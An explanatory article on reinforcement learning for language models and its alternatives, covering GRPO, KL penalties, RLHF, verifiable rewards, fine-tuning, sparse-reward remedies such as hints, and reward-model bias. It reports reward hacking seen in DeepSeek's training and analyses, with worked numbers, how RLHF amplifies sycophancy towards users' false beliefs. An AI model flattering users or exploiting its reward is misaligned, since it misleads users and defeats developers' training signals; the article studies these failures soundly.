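# Alternatives to reinforcement learning when rewards are costly, sparse or biased

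## How models are trained on rewards, and three ways to replace that

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods for training a system using scores for its own attempts. A grader scores each attempt, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers apply RL to large language models after pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, and RL then makes it more likely to produce answers people prefer or code that passes its tests.

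Reinforcement learning (RL) works only as well as its reward scores. These can be too expensive to collect, almost never positive, or consistently wrong in the same direction. Researchers have proposed many substitutes for these cases, but "alternative to RL" means quite different things in different proposals. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how RL training works.

### From a reward to an update

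In RL terms a language model is a policy: a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole response is a product,

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\times\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_1)\times\cdots\times\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,y_{<T}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $T$ for the number of tokens in the response, and $y_{<t}$ for all the tokens before position $t$. A rollout, or episode, is one complete attempt by the policy. A reward $r(x,y)$ is a number that scores the rollout, and training tries to raise its average, $J(\theta)$.

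Ordinary gradient descent gets stuck here. Tokens are discrete, and the score may come from a person or a compiler, so nobody can differentiate the reward with respect to the parameters. The policy gradient gets round this. In words, one step goes: sample a response, score it, find the direction in parameter space that would make that response more likely, and move along it by an amount proportional to the score. In symbols,

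$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

The formula follows from the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. The reward only multiplies $\nabla\log\pi$, so it doesn't have to be differentiable, and any grader that returns a number will work.

Multiplying by the raw reward works poorly, though. If a grader marks out of ten and every rollout gets a 6 or a 7, training makes every rollout more likely, and the useful information is in the small differences between scores. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, which is the expected score on that prompt. The result, called the advantage, is how much better than expected the rollout was. According to the RLHF Book, an online textbook, a baseline that doesn't depend on the particular rollout makes the gradient less noisy without changing its expected value. Proximal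 Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much of the early work on language models, estimates the baseline with an extra network about as large as the policy.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of $G$ rollouts on the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the baseline:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

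Suppose a model makes four attempts at a maths problem and receives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433\approx 1.73$ and each failure gets $-0.25/0.433\approx -0.58$. The update then raises the probability of every token in the successful attempt with the same weight of 1.73, including any mistakes the model later corrected, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other three. If all four attempts had failed, the mean and every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the group.

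Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all attempts get the same result. A single success in sixteen attempts gets an advantage of about 3.9, while each success in an evenly split group gets exactly 1. Some researchers drop the division for this reason. The RLHF Book points out, however, that a lone success on a hard problem may be just what is worth amplifying.

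PPO and GRPO also clip the update, so that one batch cannot shift the probability of a token too far. A second restraint acts over the whole run. Developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the policy for moving away from it:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

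The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price per unit of distance. This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ back in: the objective becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

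So the ideal result of RL is the reference policy with its answers reweighted by reward. Suppose the reference policy gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.1 and a wrong one otherwise, and the rewards are 1 and 0. With $\beta=1$ the optimum gives the right answer 23% of the time, with $\beta=0.5$ about 45%, and with $\beta=0.1$ more than 99.9%. An answer that the reference policy could never produce stays at probability zero whatever its reward. The reweighting is also the same whether or not the reward is correct, so a grader that wrongly adds one point to an answer multiplies its weight by $\exp(1/\beta)$, just as a deserved point would.

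Developers have moved towards weaker penalties. *DeepSeekMath* used $\beta=0.04$. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the reasoning model that made this style of training famous, used $\beta=0.001$. The model's developers also replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps. Many later recipes for reasoning models omit the penalty.

### Where the reward comes from

Everything so far leaves open who or what computes $r$. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model does, having learned from people's choices. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022. Its developers first fine-tuned a base model on around ten thousand example answers. Then people compared alternative responses to some 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict which response they preferred. Finally the policy trained with RL against that reward model on 31,000 prompts. The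 reward model usually rests on the Bradley–Terry assumption,

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

under which a one-point gap in score means that raters pick the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the response. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe, gave the method its name. It keeps the RLHF objective but gives a fixed reward $\alpha$ if the program confirms the response and zero otherwise. The program compares the final answer with the known one for maths problems and runs test cases for code. DeepSeek applied this method to its base model at scale without any example solutions, sampling 16 responses per question. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6%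 to 77.9%.

Models are often trained on both kinds of reward. For the finished R1, DeepSeek used rule-based checks on maths, code and logic, and reward models for general helpfulness and safety. It didn't use reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them during long runs, raising the score without improving the answer (reward hacking). Even in the final stage, it used preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps. The preference pairs used to train the helpfulness model were judged by another DeepSeek model instead of people.

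Three complaints about rewards recur in this literature, and people run them together more than they should.

- A costly reward is one whose labels, checks or rollouts are too expensive to obtain in the number that training needs. A laboratory assay that takes a week may return an accurate, finely graded number for every candidate molecule, and still be useless for a method that wants a million of them.
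- A sparse reward is one that the policy rarely earns, or that arrives only once at the end of a long rollout. Winning at Go, an example from Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, costs nothing to check and leaves no room for error, but a beginner playing random moves will almost never see it.
- A biased reward is one whose errors lean consistently towards some feature other than quality. An automatic essay grader that adds marks for length is cheap and returns a graded score for every essay, and more data from the same grader will not correct it.

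Unlike bias, random error tends to average out over many rollouts. DeepSeek clearly expected bias in its own pairs, since it randomised the order in which the judging model saw two responses and matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset.

### Supervised fine-tuning, and whose text the model learns from

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs no grader. It takes a fixed set $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts with target responses and raises the probability of each target token, minimising

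$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

This is the pretraining loss applied to chosen text. The sum covers only the response, so the model is not trained to write users' questions.

SFT and the policy gradient both move along $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. The policy gradient uses text sampled from the model and weights it by reward, while SFT uses text from $\mathcal{D}$ and weights it by one. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restates SFT as RL with a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ when a rollout matches the target word for word, and zero otherwise. Suppose the model would write a certain solution once in a thousand attempts. RL has to wait for that attempt and then gives it a reward of 1. SFT trains on the solution from the start, and its update is the one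 RL would make on average if the rare match earned a reward of 1,000.

Methods therefore differ in where the training text comes from. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines on-policy learning as learning from rollouts of the current model, and off-policy learning as learning from text written by an expert, another model, or an older version of the same model. It separates this from the older distinction between online and offline RL, which is whether data collection continues during training. A run that keeps gathering new rollouts from another model is therefore both online and off-policy. In large systems, "on-policy" is an approximation, because one set of machines generates text while another updates the parameters, and the rollouts usually come from a slightly outdated copy of the model.

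Off-policy text can contain steps the model would never have found, while on-policy text contains the model's own mistakes, which it needs to stop making. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, likens RL to playing game after game of chess without a coach and learning only who won. It likens imitation to watching a grandmaster, whose positions a novice will seldom reach. The comparison adds a second difference, how often the learner gets a signal. The methods can be roughly sorted by this and by whether they use on-policy or off-policy text.

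| | One score per rollout | One signal per token |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy: the current model wrote the text | RLHF and RLVR; expert iteration (sample attempts, keep the verified ones, fine-tune on them, repeat) | On-policy distillation (a stronger model grades each token of the student's attempt) |
| Off-policy: the text came from elsewhere | Training on a fixed set of preference pairs, with one verdict per pair | SFT on expert demonstrations or on a stronger model's text |

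The columns show how much outside judgement reaches the model, regardless of how the loss is written in code. Expert iteration ends with an ordinary token-by-token SFT loss, but the model wrote all those tokens itself, so the only outside information it gets is that the attempt passed. Expert iteration also moves towards the lower row during each round, because the model changes as it trains while the attempts come from the version that started the round.

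### Three things "alternative" can mean

Some alternatives use no reward. The main one is SFT on expert demonstrations, an idea older than language models. Sun and van der Schaar cite ALVINN, a self-driving system from 1988 that copied human drivers because nobody could write a reward function for good driving. Copying replaces the grader with an expert, so the method is only as affordable and sound as the expert's work.

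Other alternatives keep the same reward and feed it into a supervised update. How small a change this can be is clear from Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*. Let the reward be 0 or 1, and let $p_\theta(x)$ be the pass rate, the probability that one rollout on prompt $x$ succeeds. If $y$ is a rollout from the current policy, then

$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\big|\;r(x,y)=1\,\big].$$

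The left side is an RL goal, a higher log pass rate, and the right side is the SFT update on the model's own current successes. The plain policy gradient differs only in weighting each prompt by its pass rate, so hard prompts count less. With either method, a prompt with no successes contributes nothing.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also belongs here. Rafailov and colleagues call it "RL-free", and it needs neither a separate reward model nor sampled rollouts during training. But they derive it from the KL-regularised objective above, and it targets the same optimum. If the people who compared the answers favoured long ones, that optimum will also be biased towards long answers. A supervised update can reduce the compute needed for training and make it more stable, but it cannot correct bias in the preferences it learns from.

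The remaining alternatives keep the RL update but get the reward from a new source. Several methods presented as replacements for RL are of this kind, and on-policy distillation is the clearest example. Thinking Machines presents it as a rival to RL and compares the two on cost. In its implementation, the student generates rollouts as usual, and the code sets each token's advantage to the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, then calls the standard RL loss. Thinking Machines notes that in an RL codebase that already has a KL penalty, the switch can take one line, which replaces the reference model with the teacher. Methods that take the reward from an AI judge with written principles, or from the policy's own confidence, often have the same structure.

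A formula from Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, makes such cases easy to spot. Leaving out an optional penalty, they write each method as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_s,\;a\sim p_a}\big[w(s,a)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big],$$

where $s$ is the context so far, $a$ is what comes next, and the update treats the weight $w$ as a fixed number. In SFT the expert writes both $s$ and $a$, and $w=1$. In RL the policy writes both and $w$ is the advantage. In on-policy distillation the policy again writes both, and $w$ is $\log(\pi_{\text{teacher}}/\pi_\theta)$. Only the weight has changed. That can matter a great deal, since a teacher's opinion on every token is far denser than one verdict at the end. But the policy still has to generate its own attempts, with all the expense that involves, and the teacher's errors now do the work that the old grader's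 errors did.

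## Costly and sparse rewards: how little one attempt can teach

Generating attempts is usually the biggest expense in an RL run, but people also have to supply the judgement behind the reward, and a program or model has to check each attempt. A method that removes one of these expenses may not reduce the other two.

### What a reward costs

RLHF takes a lot of human work because raters have to compare thousands of answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that many new teams skip human data and use feedback from AI models or someone else's reward model. Automatic checks need human work too, because somebody has to write the problem and the grader. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and the startups that supply them, heard prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. A good replica of a product such as Slack, for agents to practise in, can cost around $300,000.

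A developer pays for a task once, though, and can then run as many rollouts on it as the compute budget allows. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the startup Mechanize that RL training uses about $2,400 of compute per task, which is more than most tasks cost to write. A model can also learn a lot from a few tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which RL on a single training example did about as well as RL on 7,500. The model still had to keep generating rollouts on that one example.

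Checking a maths answer against a known one takes almost no compute. Checking a coding agent's work means running the project's tests, which need a working copy of the project's software environment. Even advanced automated pipelines can build one for only a limited share of projects, according to Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*. They trained a model to judge code changes by searching through the project without executing anything. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, RL with this judge as the reward reached 62.0%, against 62.4% with real tests. But the model already scored 60.6% before RL, so there was little gain to lose by replacing the tests. Given one correct and one incorrect attempt, the judge ranks the correct one higher about 81% of the time. If its mistakes are systematic, using it in place of tests makes the reward biased.

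Generating rollouts also takes up much of the training time. Every update changes the model, so it has to keep writing new ones. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) collects measurements in which rollouts took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time of an RL step. In the paper's own tests, which used shorter responses, they took 49% and 58%. In a synchronous system, the update also has to wait for the slowest rollout in the batch. One round of rollouts for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes, according to *SortedRL* (2026).

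### Rare successes and late verdicts

A reward can be sparse because successes are rare or because it arrives only at the end of a long attempt, and these are different problems. Suppose a model succeeds on half of its attempts at each task but writes 32,000 tokens per attempt. Nearly every group of 16 rollouts will contain both successes and failures, and so will produce an update. But each rollout gets a single reward for all 32,000 tokens, which doesn't distinguish the decisive step from irrelevant arithmetic.

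Suppose instead that the task is to guess a three-digit code, and the whole answer is one token. It is clear which token deserves the credit, but only one guess in a thousand is right. Feedback on individual steps, which on-policy distillation provides, would help with the long tasks but not with guessing the code, which has no intermediate steps. In the search for a formal mathematical proof, success is often rare and it is also hard to tell which steps deserve the credit.

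A pass/fail reward also has a strict information limit. If the pass rate is $p$, one verdict carries on average at most

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This quantity, the binary entropy, measures how uncertain the verdict was beforehand. The table shows it for several pass rates, along with the share of 16-rollout groups in which every attempt fails and the average number of tokens per success, at 32,000 tokens a rollout.

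| Pass rate | Bits per rollout, at most | Groups with no success | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.0015% | 64,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 18.5% | 320,000 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 85.1% | 3.2 million |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 98.4% | 32 million |

At a pass rate of 0.1%, a success carries about 10 bits of information ($\log_2 1000$), but 999 attempts in a thousand fail, and each failure carries only about 0.0014 bits. GRPO can't use even that much, because a group of 16 failures gives no update, and at this pass rate 98.4% of groups ($0.999^{16}$) are all failures. The policy has to generate about 63 groups, or 32 million tokens, for each group that produces an update.

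Labs choose tasks with this in mind. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, and a lab might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. It is harder to establish how much the groups that give no signal harm training. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of problems on which every rollout failed and relative test performance. Both quantities change during training, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

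### Does RL waste its compute?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, built a much broader argument on this limit in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the university's AI Governance Initiative. It has five steps:

1. In pretraining, the model can learn something from every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so that is the ceiling. Later on the model can mostly guess what comes next, and about 3 bits per token are left to learn.
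2. In RL on a pass/fail task, the model gets at most 1 bit per rollout.
3. Rollouts are long. The reasoning models of 2025 wrote more than 10,000 tokens on a hard problem, which works out at less than 0.0001 bits per token.
4. Tasks are getting longer. OpenAI's o3 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and Ord guesses that it wrote around a million tokens on each. Training on such tasks would yield less than 1 bit per million tokens.
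5. So RL gives a model between a thousand and a million times less information to learn from, per hour of training, than pretraining does.

The fourth step is the least certain, because Ord had to guess the token count. But the gap would still be very large even if his guess were off by a factor of ten.

A low pass rate makes the comparison worse. If the model assigns probability $p$ to the right answer, reading that answer gives it $-\log_2 p$ bits, while being graded right or wrong on a guess gives it only $H(p)$ bits on average. At a pass rate of 0.1%, that is about 10 bits against 0.011. Scaling laws also suggest that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes roughly the same amount of compute. If so, a model that starts at one success in 100,000 will spend most of its training at pass rates where each grade provides almost no information.

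Ord raises some objections to his own argument. His figures are upper bounds, and a model may learn much less in either kind of training. A graded reward could carry more than one bit. Bits also differ in value, since whether an attempt worked nearly always matters to the task, while much internet text is of little use.

The main reply to the argument builds on that last point. Supervised training supplies many bits, but they are about predicting text, and most have little to do with getting the task done. A worked solution to an algebra problem contains the writer's variable names and turns of phrase, and SFT makes the model learn those along with the algebra. RL supplies very few bits, but they are about what the developer wants. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) puts this more formally. The useful information in $k$ rollouts on a prompt is only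 $k\cdot H(p)$ bits. But only the features of a rollout that matter for success correlate with the reward, so over many rollouts the relevant part adds up and the rest cancels out.

If that is right, RL should be able to work by changing very little in the model. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes experiments that test this using LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small add-on. An RL run on 10,000 maths problems, with 32 rollouts each, supplies at most 320,000 bits, while the smallest standard add-on for the model they used has 3 million parameters. Training that add-on worked as well as training the whole model.

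Morris and colleagues trained far fewer parameters, only 13. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, RL raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 76% to 91%, while SFT with the same 13 parameters reached 83%. With 120 parameters, RL reached 95% and SFT 84%.

This is good evidence for the reply, but weaker than it looks. The SFT run used solutions from the dataset, so the two runs differed in both the loss and the source of the text the model learned from. The same untrained model also scores 88.2% in another setup that Morris and colleagues report, so part of the 15-point gain may be due to prompts and answer formats. Even so, training just 13 parameters raised the average over six maths benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full training, so a few relevant bits can evidently improve a model substantially.

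A few relevant bits from a reward don't always teach more than a larger number of supervised bits. If the task is to memorise a random number, every supervised bit is relevant. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post on 60 small training runs, finds that a supervised learner needs about the same number of examples however many numbers are possible. With a right-or-wrong reward, the number of attempts RL needs grows in proportion to the number of possibilities. Both results match the simple theory's predictions.

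None of these experiments measures compute, which is what Ord was counting. He tries to estimate it separately in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, using OpenAI's published benchmark results to argue that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in computation at answering time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the data on RL scaling are thin, which seems fair.

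The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Ord expects RL to make models very good at the tasks they train on and to add little elsewhere, which is also what one would expect from a handful of bits that all concern one task. Both sides also accept that a model has to succeed at least occasionally before RL can improve it, since $k\cdot H(p)$ is close to zero when $p$ is, however relevant the bits are.

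### Getting the first successes

Making more attempts at each problem is a slow remedy. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 64, and standard RL still improved only slowly on hard problems. Making the policy more random doesn't help much either. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gathered problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all 128 attempts, and tried adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more tokens. The model's output became more random, and it solved hardly any more problems than before. Training for at least one success in $k$ attempts also failed, because it too requires a success to begin with.

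A curriculum starts with problems the model can sometimes solve and moves on to harder ones as it improves. Yu and colleagues survey many ways to automate this. SPEED-RL estimates each problem's pass rate from a few rollouts and uses the rest of the budget on problems of medium difficulty. GRESO skips prompts for which every rollout is predicted to get the same reward. These methods avoid many wasted rollouts, but they set aside the hardest problems, which progress on other problems may eventually bring within reach.

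Adding easier problems to the training set can hurt learning on hard ones. Qu and colleagues trained on 256 hard problems and raised the pass rate on them to 13.6%. When they added 256 easier problems, it reached only 8.2%, and with 1,000 easier ones, only 2.2%. They attribute this to ray interference, a tendency of RL to keep improving where rewards already arrive, which hinders progress elsewhere. Giving hard prompts extra weight partly helps. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this kept more prompts producing at least one success, but a prompt with no successes still contributed nothing.

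Another approach is to raise the pass rate before RL begins by training on text that resembles good solutions. Raising it from 0.1% to 2% reduces the tokens needed per success from 32 million to 1.6 million. Developers often do this in "mid-training", a stage between pretraining and RL, and some of the text comes from successful rollouts in earlier runs. But poorly chosen text can lower the pass rate. When Qu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on human-written solutions to the hard problems, its pass rate on AIME 2025 fell from 48% to 34%.

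Human solutions are much more useful as hints. For each hard problem, Qu and colleagues looked for the shortest opening of a human solution from which the model could succeed at least once. They then ran RL on an equal mix of the problems with and without these openings. The model trains only on its own continuations, not on the human text. The table gives the pass rate on the hard problems after training and the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Before training, these were 0.6% and 7.4%.

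| Training problems | Plain RL | RL with hints |
|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6% / 32.9% | 15.5% / 42.5% |
| 256 hard, 256 easier | 8.2% / 23.8% | 14.3% / 38.9% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easier | 2.2% / 25.1% | 14.0% / 36.4% |

The starting figure of 0.6% means that the model could solve some of these problems, but too rarely for 128 attempts to show it. That is why plain RL made progress when the model trained on the hard set alone, and why hints added only about two points to the pass rate there. Hints helped far more in the mixed runs, which are closer to how labs train. However, these scores are all on the training problems. In the largest mixture, hints raised the pass rate on HMMT 2025, a competition the model hadn't trained on, from 37.0% to 40.5%, but barely changed the pass rate on AIME 2025.

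Qu and colleagues think practice with a hint still helps once the hint is gone because reasoning models go back over earlier steps. While reworking the hint, the model passes through stages of the problem that it might also reach unaided. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or referring to any of the partial solution in the hint. It then did better on problems with hints and worse on problems without them, as their explanation predicts.

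Starting partway through a task can, in principle, greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to learn it. In a task with 20 yes-or-no choices where only one sequence earns the reward, a learner guessing at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. When it starts with the first 19 choices already made correctly, it succeeds half the time and learns the last one. It then starts after the first 18, and keeps moving the start back one choice at a time. If one success is enough to learn each choice, the whole sequence takes about 40 attempts. Setlur and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified version of their method, which also starts rollouts from partial solutions.

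Their partial solutions came from the model itself. They took 1,000 problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed to solve in 512 attempts, and kept sampling until each had one correct solution. Then they cut each solution at three random points, between 40% and 80% of the way through, and trained on these partial solutions along with the original problems. This reached the same training reward as SFT followed by RL with half the compute, even counting the initial search. On AIME 2025, the pass rate rose from 38.2% to 61.3%.

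The model could also move away from the approach in the fragment. On one problem, many of the fragments mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and the model at first used it in about 90% of its attempts and Dirichlet's theorem in fewer than 2%. During training it moved towards Dirichlet's theorem.

Other methods differ mainly in when the hint appears. Both *MENTOR* (2026) and *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) add a hint only when every attempt in a group has failed, and leave the reward unchanged. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes using the technique on a large production model, which is given part of a reasoning outline on hard problems and sees less of it as training goes on. With all of these methods, the model may learn to succeed only with hints. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by training a second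 model to write the hints and rewarding that model less when the solver's success depends heavily on them.

Hints require a solution. If nobody has written one, the model has to find it by sampling, which takes $1/p$ attempts on average at a pass rate of $p$. This search is needed only once per problem. Qu and colleagues warn that hints may not be enough where the model lacks the knowledge to build on them. A rollout that starts from a hint also still receives only one reward, at the end, so the model succeeds more often but the reward doesn't show which steps led to success.

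## Biased rewards from human feedback: why optimisation enlarges raters' errors

Curricula and hints help a model earn rewards more often, but this is useful only if those rewards go to good answers. In RLHF the grader is a model trained on people's choices, and it sometimes rewards answers merely for being long, confident or agreeable. Optimisation then makes such answers much more common than the raters' mild preference for them would suggest.

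### Fitting a reward to people's choices

A reward model is typically a language model whose final layer outputs a single score instead of a next token. Its training set consists of prompts $x$, each with an answer $y_w$ that a rater preferred and an answer $y_l$ that the rater rejected. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

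which makes the observed choices as likely as possible under the Bradley–Terry assumption. Each pair pushes the two scores apart, and the push is stronger when the current scores contradict the rater. With plenty of data, the gap between two answers settles at the log-odds of the raters' choice, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. An answer that wins 62% of comparisons against another ends up about 0.5 points above it, and one that wins 90% ends up 2.2 points above.

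The loss includes raters' choices but not their reasons. Raters may pick a detailed answer because the detail is useful, but detailed answers are also longer, so a model can predict many of the choices from length alone. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes that even a mild length imbalance in the data can become a strong correlation between length and reward. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 in one reward model, even though the preferred answers in its training data were 84 tokens shorter on average. Some of that correlation may be justified, since longer answers can be better.

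Reward models can also treat confidence as a sign of quality. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of a leading benchmark, by adding a short expression of doubt to some answers. All five tended to score an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced their accuracy at picking it by an average of 22.6%.

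Reward models also learn to favour agreement with the user, which researchers call sycophancy when it comes at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues compared pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features to see which predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although the data favoured truthful answers too. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) qualifies this finding. Across three preference datasets, preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, ties were common, and the largest margins were often in cases where agreeing was appropriate. The data therefore encourage flattery mainly on certain kinds of prompt.

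Unlike random mistakes, these leanings favour some answers over others. Suppose raters click the wrong button at random a fifth of the time. An answer that deserves to win 90% of comparisons then wins 74%, and its lead shrinks from 2.2 points to about 1. The better answer is still ahead, equally good answers are still tied, and the gaps can be measured more precisely by collecting more comparisons. Suppose instead that raters give every agreeing answer a bonus worth 0.5 points. The fitted reward will include that bonus, and another million comparisons from the same raters will only make the estimate of the bonus more precise.

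Experiments confirm that reward models tolerate a lot of random noise. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), results followed the same scaling trend, though a little less tightly, after noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model remained competitive when 25% of labels were randomly corrupted. Shared bias is also harder to detect than noise. Quality control usually looks for raters who disagree with the others, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that this misses a bias that raters share because they work under the same conditions.

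### How a mild lean becomes a strong habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how far optimisation moves any behaviour. Let $g(x,y)$ measure the behaviour, for example 1 if an answer endorses a false belief in the prompt and 0 if it corrects it. They write $\beta$ for the strength of optimisation, which is the inverse of the weight $\beta$ on the KL penalty. In terms of the penalty weight, their theorem is

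$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

A behaviour becomes more common exactly when its covariance with the exponentiated reward is positive, meaning that the two tend to be high together among the starting model's answers. This follows because the optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$, so the new average of $g$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g\,e^{r/\beta}]/Z$. Subtracting the old average leaves the covariance divided by $Z$.

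One of the paper's example prompts asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and the user adds that they think it can. Suppose that 30% of the starting model's answers agree, that the rest correct the mistake, and that agreement earns 0.5 more reward. At $\beta=0.25$, each agreeing answer gets $e^{0.5/0.25}=e^2\approx 7.39$ times the weight of a correction, and the share of agreeing answers becomes

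$$\frac{0.3\times 7.39}{0.3\times 7.39+0.7}\approx 0.76.$$

The theorem gives the same result. The covariance is $0.3\times0.7\times6.39\approx1.34$ and the average weight is 2.92, so agreement rises by 46 percentage points, from 30% to 76%.

The reward model learns a lead of 0.5 from raters who choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. A modest bias in the raters has therefore turned a model that was usually right into one that is usually wrong. At $\beta=1$ agreement would rise only to 41%, and at $\beta=0.1$ it would reach 98%. The result also depends on the starting model. If only 1% of its answers agree, the same reward at $\beta=0.25$ raises this to just 7%.

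Optimisation doesn't always favour the type of answer with the higher average reward. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, while 2% of corrections earn 3 and the rest earn 0, so corrections average only 0.06. At $\beta=1$, the share of agreeing answers rises from 30% to 46%. At $\beta=0.25$, the few excellent corrections get so much weight that the share falls below 1%. Rare flattering answers with very high scores could come to dominate in the same way.

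Optimisation can only enlarge a bias towards agreement that the reward already contains, so Shapira and colleagues trace the bias back to raters' labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can make the average rewards of the two kinds differ. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing answers get the higher average reward exactly when the log-odds of choosing them, averaged over such pairs, are positive. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. For example, if they win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, they win 54% overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative.

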